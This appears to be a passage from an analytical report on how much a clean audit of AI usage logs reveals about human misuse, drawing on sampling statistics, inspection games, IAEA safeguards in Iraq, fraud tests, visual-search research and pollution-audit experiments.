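The choice of unit affects automated monitors, too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's internal calculations as it runs. In one test, harmless sessions ran to as many as 1.02 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which gave the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. On isolated requests, monitors based on language models outperformed it when false alarms had to stay below 10%. A company that has measured sensitivity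 on single requests therefore can't assume the same figure for whole sessions, let alone for accounts.

### Reading what the monitor passed

When people read only the sessions that a monitor flags and find no misuse, there may have been none, or the monitor may have missed it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial in which an automated observer checked an AI agent system for 12 days and raised no alerts. The trial was supposed to report the observer's precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, but with no alerts this was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. People also found no failures that the observer had missed, perhaps because there were none.

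To find out what a monitor misses, people have to read some of the records it did not flag. An unflagged sample is a random sample of those records. Lawyers use the same method after software has helped them choose which documents to read in a lawsuit. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", and an elusion test checks a random sample of the unread documents. In the "accept on zero" version, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) discuss in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, the search ends if the sample contains no relevant documents. Some early legal reviews used a sample of 2,399 documents, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a later "odd fixation" on that number.

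An elusion test can work well in law because relevant documents are fairly common. Lewis and colleagues describe it as typical, or even low, for 1% to 3% of a collection to be relevant. Suppose lawyers have found 30,000 relevant documents, left 900,000 unread, and found nothing relevant in a random sample of 2,400 of those. By the rule of three, they have missed at most about 1,125 relevant documents, so they have found at least 96% of them.

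The same test is much weaker for rare misuse. Suppose a monitor flags 100,000 sessions in the example log, including 35 of the 50 violations. The other 15 are among the 9.9 million unflagged sessions, and reviewers who read 10,000 of these have a 1.5% chance of finding any. If they find none, the upper bound on missed violations is 2,970, so the company can say only that its monitor caught between 1% and 100% of the misuse. A low elusion rate isn't reassuring by itself, because a monitor that flagged nothing would leave misuse in only 0.0005% of unflagged sessions.

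Reviewers can get more from the unflagged sample by drawing heavily from sessions the monitor scored just below its threshold. But they should still draw some from the rest, because the monitor may give a very low score to a kind of misuse it doesn't recognise at all. Lewis and colleagues assume that, to avoid bias, different people read the random sample and the main collection.

They also warn against repeating the test until it succeeds. If 0.1% of unflagged sessions contain misuse, auditors who read 1,000 of those sessions have a 37% chance of finding no misuse. If the company makes an ineffective change and draws a new sample after each failure, it has a 75% chance of getting a clean result within three attempts. In legal reviews, lawyers at least use the documents from a failed test to improve the search, but the final estimate is still too optimistic. Readers of a clean result should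 therefore ask how many samples the auditors drew.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

A 95% upper bound doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that prevalence is below it. To get that probability, readers also need a prior, which is how likely they thought misuse was before the audit.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's log contains a certain amount of misuse and a 90% chance that it contains none. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would have misuse. If the detection probability is 30%, auditors would catch 30 of those and give the other 70 clean results. The 900 companies without misuse would also get clean results, assuming auditors never make false accusations. Misuse would then be present at 70 of the 970 companies with clean results, or about 7.2%. With a detection probability of 95%, it would be present at 5 of 905, or about 0.6%.

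If the prior probability of misuse is q and the audit would detect misuse with probability D, the probability of misuse after a clean result is q(1 − D)/(1 − qD). The table applies this formula to different values of q.

| Probability of misuse before the audit | After a clean result with D = 5% | With D = 30% | With D = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
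| 50% | 49% | 41% | 4.8% |

The D = 5% column corresponds to the perfect review of 10,000 sessions. After more than 800 hours of review with no findings, a reader who started at a probability of 10% should be at 9.5%. The company's critics and supporters would still disagree almost as much as they did before the review.

The same clean result can be strong evidence against widespread misuse. Suppose the reader splits the 10% evenly between 5,000 violations and 50 violations. A perfect review of 10,000 sessions would almost certainly have caught at least one of 5,000 violations, so the probability of that case falls from 5% to about 0.03%. The probability of 50 violations stays at about 5%. The total therefore falls from 10% to about 5%, nearly all of it from the 50-violation case, which the audit was unlikely to detect.

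Readers who are unsure of the rate can instead put a prior on every possible prevalence. Winkler and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the prior when a sample contains no cases. In their version of the contrast agent example, doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, those doctors should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, while the rule of three gives 1.8%. Much of the difference comes from what the doctors believed beforehand. Several standard priors that are supposed to be neutral also give very different answers. With only ten observations, their 95% upper limits range from almost zero to 24%.

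Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be open about their prior and use all the information they have. In a misuse audit, however, a company may start out trusting its own executives much more than outsiders do. If it reports only its final probability, readers can't tell how much of the reassurance came from the audit. Publishing the audit's probability of detecting stated amounts of misuse would let readers apply their own priors.

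An upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. One of the three researchers had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper bound for the false alarm rate put the chance that she had the disorder at under 2%. A prior based on expert advice gave an average false alarm rate about a third as high, which raised the chance to about 5%. In an AI audit, using the upper bound for a monitor's false alarm rate would likewise make a flagged employee look more likely to be innocent. That reduces the risk of a false accusation but increases the risk of missing a violation.

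### What a larger sample cannot fix

These calculations assume that misses are independent, that the sampling frame is complete and that the auditors know their reviewers' sensitivity. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and reading more sessions does little to fix the problem.

Reviewers' mistakes can share a cause, in which case they are not independent. If reviewers have an independent 50% chance of recognising each of the 50 violations in the example, reading 1.16 million sessions gives a 95% detection probability. But suppose all the violations rely on one trick, which the reviewers have a 50% chance of knowing, and they recognise every violation they read if they know it and none if they don't. The average recognition rate is still 50%, but the detection probability cannot exceed 50%, even if they read all 10 million sessions.

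An incomplete sampling frame imposes a similar limit. Williams and colleagues' sample of 700,000 conversations left out OpenAI's employees, its enterprise customers, developers using its programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The Next Web reported that Anthropic recorded no flags on its contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, so a sample of its flagged conversations from that period would have contained nothing from those platforms. If there is a 30% chance that any misuse took place outside the frame, the audit has at most a 70% chance of detecting it. A reader who initially put the probability of misuse at 10% should then keep it above 3%, however many clean sessions the auditors read.

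Auditors usually have to guess their sensitivity, and it may be lower against people who know what reviewers look for. If auditors read 580,000 sessions from the example log and assume they miss nothing, they will claim a 95% detection probability. If they recognise only one violation in ten, the true probability is about 25%. Williams and colleagues had only limited evidence for their assumption that ten occurrences would be enough. Their method would have caught one earlier kind of misbehaviour, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, but that behaviour was fairly common.

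Reading more sessions doesn't correct a guess about reviewers' sensitivity, because they count any violation they fail to recognise as an innocent session. Measuring it requires giving them known violations and counting how many they catch.

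## When the people audited know how the audit works

The sampling calculations so far assume that misuse is fixed before the auditors arrive. In the example log, the location of the 50 violations didn't depend on which entries the auditors chose to read. This is a fair assumption about careless employees, who don't think about the audit. But people who do think about it may change when or where they break the rules, or decide not to break them.

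A clean result deserves more trust than the sampling arithmetic suggests if fear of the audit makes people follow the rules, and less if they only learn where auditors don't look. In the previous section, reading 10,000 sessions from the sensitive group gave a 79% detection probability if 30 of the violations were in that group, and 0% if none were. Someone who knew the auditors' plan could reduce the probability to 0% by keeping violations out of that group.

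In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit with a 30% detection probability lowered a reader's probability of misuse from 10% to 7.2%. But if the only people willing to break the rule are those who know they face a 3% chance of detection, the reader should lower it only to 9.7%.

### The deterrence threshold

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which model an inspector and an "inspectee" who could gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents them as an extension of statistical testing and surveys their uses in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants first to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

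In the simplest version, a person gains g from a violation that goes undetected, loses P if the inspector catches it, and gets zero for obeying. If the chance of being caught for this one act is d, breaking the rule is worth on average

(1 − d)g − dP

This is negative when d is greater than g/(g + P), so a rational person who cares only about the average outcome will obey. A more general formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same threshold.

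If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. The seven-step audit described earlier had a 21% chance of reporting a single act, which would be enough to deter it. A random sample of 10,000 sessions from 10 million is below the threshold, because it gives each act at most a 0.1% chance of detection. To deter anyone with that sample, the penalty would have to be about 1,000 times the gain.

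If the person is instead a leader who appoints the disciplinary panel and can reduce the penalty from 90 to 1, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. An audit that easily deters an employee would do little to deter this leader, even if it were equally likely to catch either.

The formula also assumes that people lose their gain when they are caught. If they keep it, the threshold becomes g/P, which is about 11% for the employee. No audit would deter the leader, because even certain detection leaves a net gain of 9. An official who misused AI to win an election and stays in office after being exposed would be in this position.

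Real people may misjudge the odds, and outsiders can only guess at g and P. The threshold is still useful for checking claims that an audit deters violations, since anyone making such a claim should be able to say roughly what a violator stands to gain and lose.

### Random checks and published odds

People can work around a predictable inspection schedule. If the inspector never visits in July, the inspectee can break the rule in July, and if the inspector switches to July, the inspectee can switch to August. The inspector therefore does best by being unpredictable. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses an early version of this game, in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods or events.

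Suppose an inspector can make three visits a year, and each visit catches any violation committed that month. If the inspector announces the months, violators are safe in the other nine. If the inspector draws the three months at random, every month has a 25% chance of a visit. But people who can count the visits could wait until after the third one to break the rules. There is a 75% chance that the third visit comes before December, which leaves them at least one month without risk.

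Von Stengel's solution to the game improves on this by saving visits for later in the year. If the penalty is nine times the gain, as in the employee's case, the chance of a risk-free month falls to about 7%. Von Stengel also mentions that the frequency of inspections could be fixed instead of their number. If the inspector decided at random each month, with an 11% chance of a visit, the odds would stay above the employee's 10% threshold all year, including December, with only 1.3 visits a year on average.

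Publishing these odds can make the audit more effective. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation saves 20. An inspector who decides month by month will visit only if the chance of a violation is at least 5%. If staff always obeyed, the visits would stop, so in equilibrium they break the rule about 5% of the time. If the inspector commits in advance to the random schedule, staff have no reason to expect the visits to stop. Von Stengel, building on work by the mathematician Michael Maschler, shows that the inspector can then keep the same odds and staff will obey for as long as any inspections remain.

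The commitment has to be believable, so someone other than the inspector should be able to check that the draw took place and that the inspector followed it. The odds can be public, but each result has to stay secret until the inspection.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies this approach to organisations that hold a lot of personal information. Its main example is a hospital that audits which patient records its employees open. The researchers assume that employees know the audit policy, and compare the policy to a cryptographic algorithm, which should be secure even when everyone knows how it works. They also assume that harsh punishment can harm the hospital, because a fearful workplace can be less productive, so the hospital can't simply replace auditing with enormous fines.

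More tempting records need more frequent checks. If a celebrity's file is worth 30 to a snooping employee, a neighbour's is worth 10 and the penalty is 90, deterring the employee takes a 25% chance of an audit for the celebrity's file and a 10% chance for the neighbour's. A hospital that audited only celebrities' files would leave the neighbour's unprotected. Blocki and colleagues describe a solution in which the hospital spreads its checks so that all the records it audits are equally tempting.

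That solution assumes that auditors can check every target. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some of them. If nobody on the audit team may open the chief executive's sessions, the probability of detecting a violation in those sessions is zero, however the team randomises its other checks.

Games with many people being audited may also have several stable outcomes, and people may be honest in some but not others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) judges an audit policy by its worst stable outcome instead of assuming that everyone will tell the truth.

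### How nuclear inspectors set a target

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, for example 8 kg of plutonium. Their target might be to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a stated time, with a stated probability.

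The time limit depends partly on how quickly a country could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, but one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. An inspection that discovered missing metal a year later might be accurate but too late to be useful.

To choose a sample size, inspectors first calculate how many containers a country would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. If a store has N containers and the country would have to empty D of them, inspectors who accept a probability β of missing the diversion should check N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers, rounded up. This is the previous section's formula for a finite log, solved for the sample size and assuming perfect reviewers.

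Critics dispute the goal amount. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that a technically advanced country could make a 20-kiloton weapon from 3 kg of plutonium. The table shows how much the goal amount matters for a store of 1,000 containers of 0.5 kg each. The detection probabilities are the IAEA's usual low, medium and high levels.

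| Desired detection probability | Containers to check if the goal is 8 kg | Containers to check if the goal is 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 37 |
| 50% | 43 | 110 |
| 90% | 135 | 319 |

The actual detection probability may be lower, because a measurement can fail to reveal that material is missing. The IAEA calls the chance that a measurement does reveal it the identification probability, which corresponds to a reviewer's sensitivity. For an AI log, a comparable target might be a 90% chance of detecting, within a month, any official who has run twenty prohibited searches of employees' messages. Readers could then argue about whether twenty was the right number, much as NPEC's paper argues about 8 kg.

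Nuclear inspectors also try to be unpredictable. They normally give a day's or a week's notice of routine inspections, depending on the material, but may carry out some with no notice. At fuel fabrication plants, operators file data in near real time and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, which lets the inspectors compare the plant with figures filed before the visit. To stop two plants from passing the same material back and forth to cover a shortage, inspectors may visit both at once.

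### What Iraq left out of its declarations

Even a well-designed sample can cover only what is in the sampling frame. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections of the nuclear material and facilities it declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes twice-yearly visits to the Tuwaitha research centre. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

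Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, which went undetected for a decade. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who then led the agency's Iraq office, writes that most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. He blames a shared assumption that countries would keep their promises, which left inspectors to verify only what each country had declared.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal its weapons material and gave inspectors much wider powers. The first team quickly located most of the declared nuclear material. Iraqi staff had buried reactor fuel during the bombing, and they showed the inspectors where it was. An audit of the declared items would have looked reassuring.

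That July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. According to an IAEA report, the second inspection team had already concluded from its own evidence that Iraq was enriching uranium with electromagnets.

Inspectors now distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the country says it is, in the stated amount. It is complete if the country has left nothing out. In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks of both. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors also came to rely on evidence other than the country's own records, such as satellite images, reports from other governments and tiny particles wiped from surfaces.

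The agency's conclusions now reflect this distinction. If a country has both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. Its agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan cover only specified items, so its 2024 conclusion for them applied only to the material, facilities and other items under safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. A company that audits one of its AI systems could likewise name that system in its result and make no claim about the others.

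### What an insider may know or control

Deciding what to declare, as Iraq's government did, is only one way an insider can weaken an audit. An informed insider is someone in the audited organisation who knows or can influence what is logged, sampled and looked for. The table sorts this knowledge and control by the part of the audit it affects.

| What the insider knows or controls | Example | What readers can no longer infer |
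|---|---|---|
| Timing | A plant's managers learn a week ahead that inspectors are coming | That other months were like the audited one |
| Selection | An official knows which group of sessions the auditors will read | That the rest of the log is like the sample |
| Criteria | An agency head rewrites the policy that auditors check against | That records without findings contain no misuse |
| The record | A government leaves a programme out of its declaration | That the log shows what people did |
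| The auditor's job | A director decides whether to renew the auditor's contract | That the report includes everything the auditors found |

There is evidence that these problems are real. Experiments covered in the next section show that firms respond to inspection schedules, and in financial auditing, people have leaked lists of planned inspections.

Employees who know how an audit works usually weaken it less than employees who control it. If auditors draw one session in ten at random, an employee who knows this still faces a 10% chance that they will read any given session, whereas one who chooses the sessions can leave out any that would reveal a violation. Random selection is less useful for protecting the audit's criteria, because staff need to know the rules to follow them. Auditors can, however, publish the rules without listing every sign of a violation they look for.

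Controlling the record or the auditor's job does more damage because it affects every session at once. The power to dismiss the auditor lowers the chance of a report, and a leader who has it may also be able to reduce the penalty, which raises the deterrence threshold. The IAEA appoints nuclear inspectors, which gives them some protection, but a country must still agree to each inspector the agency proposes to send.

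### The costs and traces of avoidance

One reply is that avoiding an audit takes effort and leaves evidence elsewhere. The inspection game shows how the effort can deter violations. Suppose the employee gains 10 if undetected and loses 90 if caught, and the effort of avoidance reduces the payoff by 4 either way. The violation is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 6%, rather than 10%, so some people who could avoid the audit won't find it worth the effort.

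Other people may discover what the auditors miss. Blocki and colleagues assume that outsiders, such as the government or investigative journalists, expose violations on unaudited targets. Suppose an insider has reduced the audit's chance of detection to 3%, but coworkers and journalists have an independent 20% chance of exposing the act. The combined chance is about 22%, which is enough to deter the employee but not the leader whose penalty is only 1.

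Readers can also consider whether the outsiders have exposed any misuse. Someone who began with a 10% probability of misuse would lower it to 9.7% after the clean audit alone, but to about 8% if the outsiders had also exposed nothing. The lack of reports is evidence only if the outsiders could have noticed the misuse, were free to report it, and have had enough time to do so.

Iraq's attempts at concealment left many traces. Thorne describes burned records, debris scattered over bombed buildings to hide their former use, and a supposed transformer factory whose electricity supply was far too large. But inspectors saw most of this only after a war had given them access. During the 1980s, nobody put the available clues together in time. Baute thinks inspectors would have learned more about Iraq's intentions if they had had their later powers and been able to combine public sources with information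 from other governments.

Iraq also had a clean result that held up. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, though it wanted more time to finish its investigation. Baute reported in 2004 that nothing found since the invasion had contradicted that finding. As an IAEA official, he was not a neutral judge of the agency's record, but the American-led search for weapons had reached a similar view.

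By then inspectors could go almost anywhere without notice, and they had years of documents to compare with what they saw. They could be fairly confident of noticing a large programme, because it would need buildings, equipment and many people. Baute likewise claims a deterrent effect of inspections only for prohibited activity "of significant scale". An AI audit with comparable access could make a long campaign involving many staff look unlikely. It would provide much less evidence about a leader who needed only one session and could remove it from the log.

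## Experiments on auditors and inspected firms

The earlier examples used invented figures for sensitivity. Researchers can measure it by planting violations and seeing whether anyone catches them. They can also take their own measurements and compare them with what the auditors reported. Most of this evidence comes from fields outside AI, such as health insurance, airport security and pollution control.

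### Fictitious people with real insurance

The US government subsidises health insurance for people who meet income and other conditions, and many of them apply through a federal marketplace. GAO tested the marketplace's checks for 2014 to 2016 by applying on behalf of people who didn't exist. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from a new round with 20 invented applicants. The investigators posed as ordinary customers, and when the marketplace asked for proof, they sent either forged documents or nothing.

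In October 2024 the investigators applied for cover for four of the 20, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. All four received fully subsidised cover for the rest of the year. The investigators then applied for all 20 for 2025, and the marketplace approved 19. They dropped the other application when a broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one policy for lack of proof of citizenship. The remaining 18 were active in September 2025 and together cost more than $10,000 a month.

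Excluding the dropped application, the checks had caught one of 19, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 26%, even if the 19 had been a random sample of fraudulent applications. The 19 were not a random sample, and GAO warns that the results don't generalise to everyone enrolled. The test also doesn't estimate how common fraud is, only how often the checks catch it.

In two of the 2024 cases, the software flagged the applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified, but the brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through. In one of these cases, the marketplace later said it had confirmed the applicant's income from documents that nobody had sent. In the seven-step chain, recognition succeeded but the next step, judging the case a violation, failed. An AI monitor's flags would be similarly ineffective if the people handling them could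 dismiss them without evidence.

GAO also searched the marketplace's enrolment data. In 2023, more than 125 policies used the same Social Security number, with a combined total of over 26,000 days of cover, or about 71 years. A clerk approving any one of those policies might have seen nothing odd, but the pattern is obvious in the full data. Most cases are less clear. More than 29,000 numbers had over a year's worth of cover that year, which GAO says could result from identity theft, invented identities or typing errors.

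### Why searchers miss rare targets

Airport screeners have also done badly in covert tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report by Fishel and colleagues for miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The paper also gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists.

Part of the explanation may be that screeners almost never see a weapon. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms.

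The effect may be stronger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, not on how often players saw illegal items in general. Reviewers of an AI log who regularly find employees pasting in customer records could therefore still be bad at noticing an executive's search for a whistleblower.

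Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separately analyzed how well people could tell targets from other objects and how much evidence people needed before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the evidence people needed rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no statistically significant change. Novices and professionals did not differ significantly.

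The size of this shift is uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments also used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, whereas violations in the example log are thousands of times rarer, at 50 in 10 million sessions.

The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right, probably because they kept learning that "nothing there" was the correct answer. Caruso and colleagues therefore think that laboratory studies may overstate how large the effect is in workplaces where people rarely find out about their mistakes. In some tasks where people categorize items without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect. As clear examples become rarer, people widen the category to include borderline cases.

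*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty answers they can correct if given the chance. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of common targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

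A later experiment suggests that the benefit can extend to professionals. In the study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays. The fourth set contained many banned objects, and the others contained few. The screeners were better at detecting the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

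### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Auditors can also miss violations because they have an incentive not to find them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must file a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of an alternative, run with the state regulator. The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

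The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers chose at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The other plants kept the usual system, but near the end of the trial the engineers also took readings at a sample of them without warning the auditors.

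Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they passed 93% of plants, although the engineers found 59% over the limit. The auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Auditors seem to have invented many of the figures. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

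The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. The table assumes that the engineers' readings are correct and that every violation the auditors reported was real.

| | Usual system | New system |
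|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Implied sensitivity | 35% | 86% |
| Share of passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

Based on the overall violation rate, a reading under the usual system had a 44% probability of being over the limit. A pass from the auditor lowered that only to 34%. Under the new system, a pass lowered the probability from about 39% to 8%. These estimates are approximate, partly because the auditors and engineers usually measured on different days and pollution varies.

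About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the usual one. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Among plants under the new system, the dirtiest made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

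Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit.

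### Cleaner air on monitored days

Evidence from the United States suggests that polluters respond to known schedules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a national network of monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. To save money, it lets many monitors run only one day in six, and has published the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle, from 2001 to 2013.

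The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it almost vanished when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When a one-in-six monitor closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days rather than moving their emissions to other days.

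Local governments may have helped. They face penalties if their area fails, and when they expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, although this accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, found larger gaps than Zou had, and at different types of sites. When monitors were off, pollution was about 9% higher at sites scheduled to run every third day and 4% higher at sites meant to run daily. Zou had found no significant gap at either type. The evaluation's result for sites scheduled to run every sixth day was inconclusive.

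The two analyses used different years and pollution estimates, and they defined an unmonitored day differently. Zou compared days on the published calendar, while the inspectors compared days when a monitor was actually on or off. A daily monitor has no scheduled days off, so a gap there can't come from polluters reading the calendar. The inspectors suggest that local agencies might switch monitors off when they expect high pollution, but they say their results don't show malicious behaviour at any particular site. Mu, Rubin and Zou developed a test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, which checks whether monitors go offline when the same government has issued a pollution alert.

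The inspectors identified 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off. Adjusting for this gap would move 18% of them from meeting the standard to failing it. The EPA agreed to share the calendar only with state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories. That should make it harder for factories to plan around the schedule, but the local governments whose warnings followed the schedule could still do so.

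### What these sensitivities do to a clean result

The table below applies the measured sensitivities to the earlier example, a log of 10 million sessions. The third column gives the 95% upper bound on the number of sessions with misuse if auditors read 10,000 random sessions and find nothing. The last column gives the updated probability of misuse if they read the entire log and find nothing, for a reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the log contained exactly one violation and a 90% chance that it contained none.

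| Source of the figure | Sensitivity | Upper bound after 10,000 clean sessions | Probability of misuse after a clean review of the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory searchers, targets in half of images | 93% | 3,200 | 0.8% |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | 86% | 3,500 | 1.5% |
| Laboratory searchers, targets in 1% of images | 70% | 4,300 | 3.2% |
| Gujarat auditors, usual system | 35% | 8,600 | 6.7% |
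| Game players, rarest items | 27% | 11,100 | 7.5% |
| Airport screeners, worst reported result | 5% | 60,000 | 9.5% |

None of these people were reading AI logs, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on sensitivity. For the random sample, the bound based on laboratory searchers with common targets and the bound based on game players with the rarest items differ by a factor of about 3.4. The difference matters more when auditors read all the logs. A reader who assumed 93% sensitivity would consider the question nearly settled, but if the true figure was 27%, most of the original suspicion should remain.

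The first and third rows also show how a company could overestimate its reviewers' sensitivity in good faith. Reviewers might catch 93% of violations in a test where half the records contain them, but 70% or fewer in real work, where violations are rare.

### When nearly every flag is false

The rarity of violations causes a separate problem for monitors, even if their sensitivity never changes. Suppose a monitor reads every session in the example log and catches 35 of the 50 violations. The table shows how many sessions without violations the monitor would flag at different false alarm rates, and how long people would take to review all the flags at five minutes each.

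| False alarm rate | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 290 | 840 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 4 | 11 |

When innocent sessions vastly outnumber guilty ones, almost every session flagged by a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate will be innocent, because 1% of the innocent sessions is still far more than all the guilty ones. This is known as the base-rate problem, and it means that a flag needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of wrongdoing.

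Human review helps, but it may still leave mostly false accusations. Suppose reviewers checking the flags from the first row recognise 70% of the real violations and wrongly condemn 1% of the innocent sessions. They would report about 25 real violations and 1,000 false ones. To avoid this, reviewers have to demand strong evidence, which is reasonable but makes them dismiss more real violations. If they check 100,000 flags and report nothing, a reader can't tell whether there were no violations or the reviewers had learned to dismiss everything.

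### Whether monitors escape the effect

An automated monitor with a fixed threshold should avoid the shift that Caruso and colleagues measured in people, because boredom and a growing expectation of innocence don't affect it. Reading every log also removes sampling error. But people choose the threshold, and if they raise it because they are tired of false flags, they make the same tradeoff as a human searcher who starts to require more evidence. A monitor may also be poor at detecting rare kinds of misuse if its developers had few examples to train or test it on.

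Violations are still rare among the monitor's flags that people review. At a 1% false alarm rate, only 0.035% of those flags are real, which is below the 0.15% level at which the game players found just 27% of items. If reviewers also found 27%, they would recognise about nine of the 35 violations that the monitor had caught. A single violation would then have about an 81% chance of going undetected.

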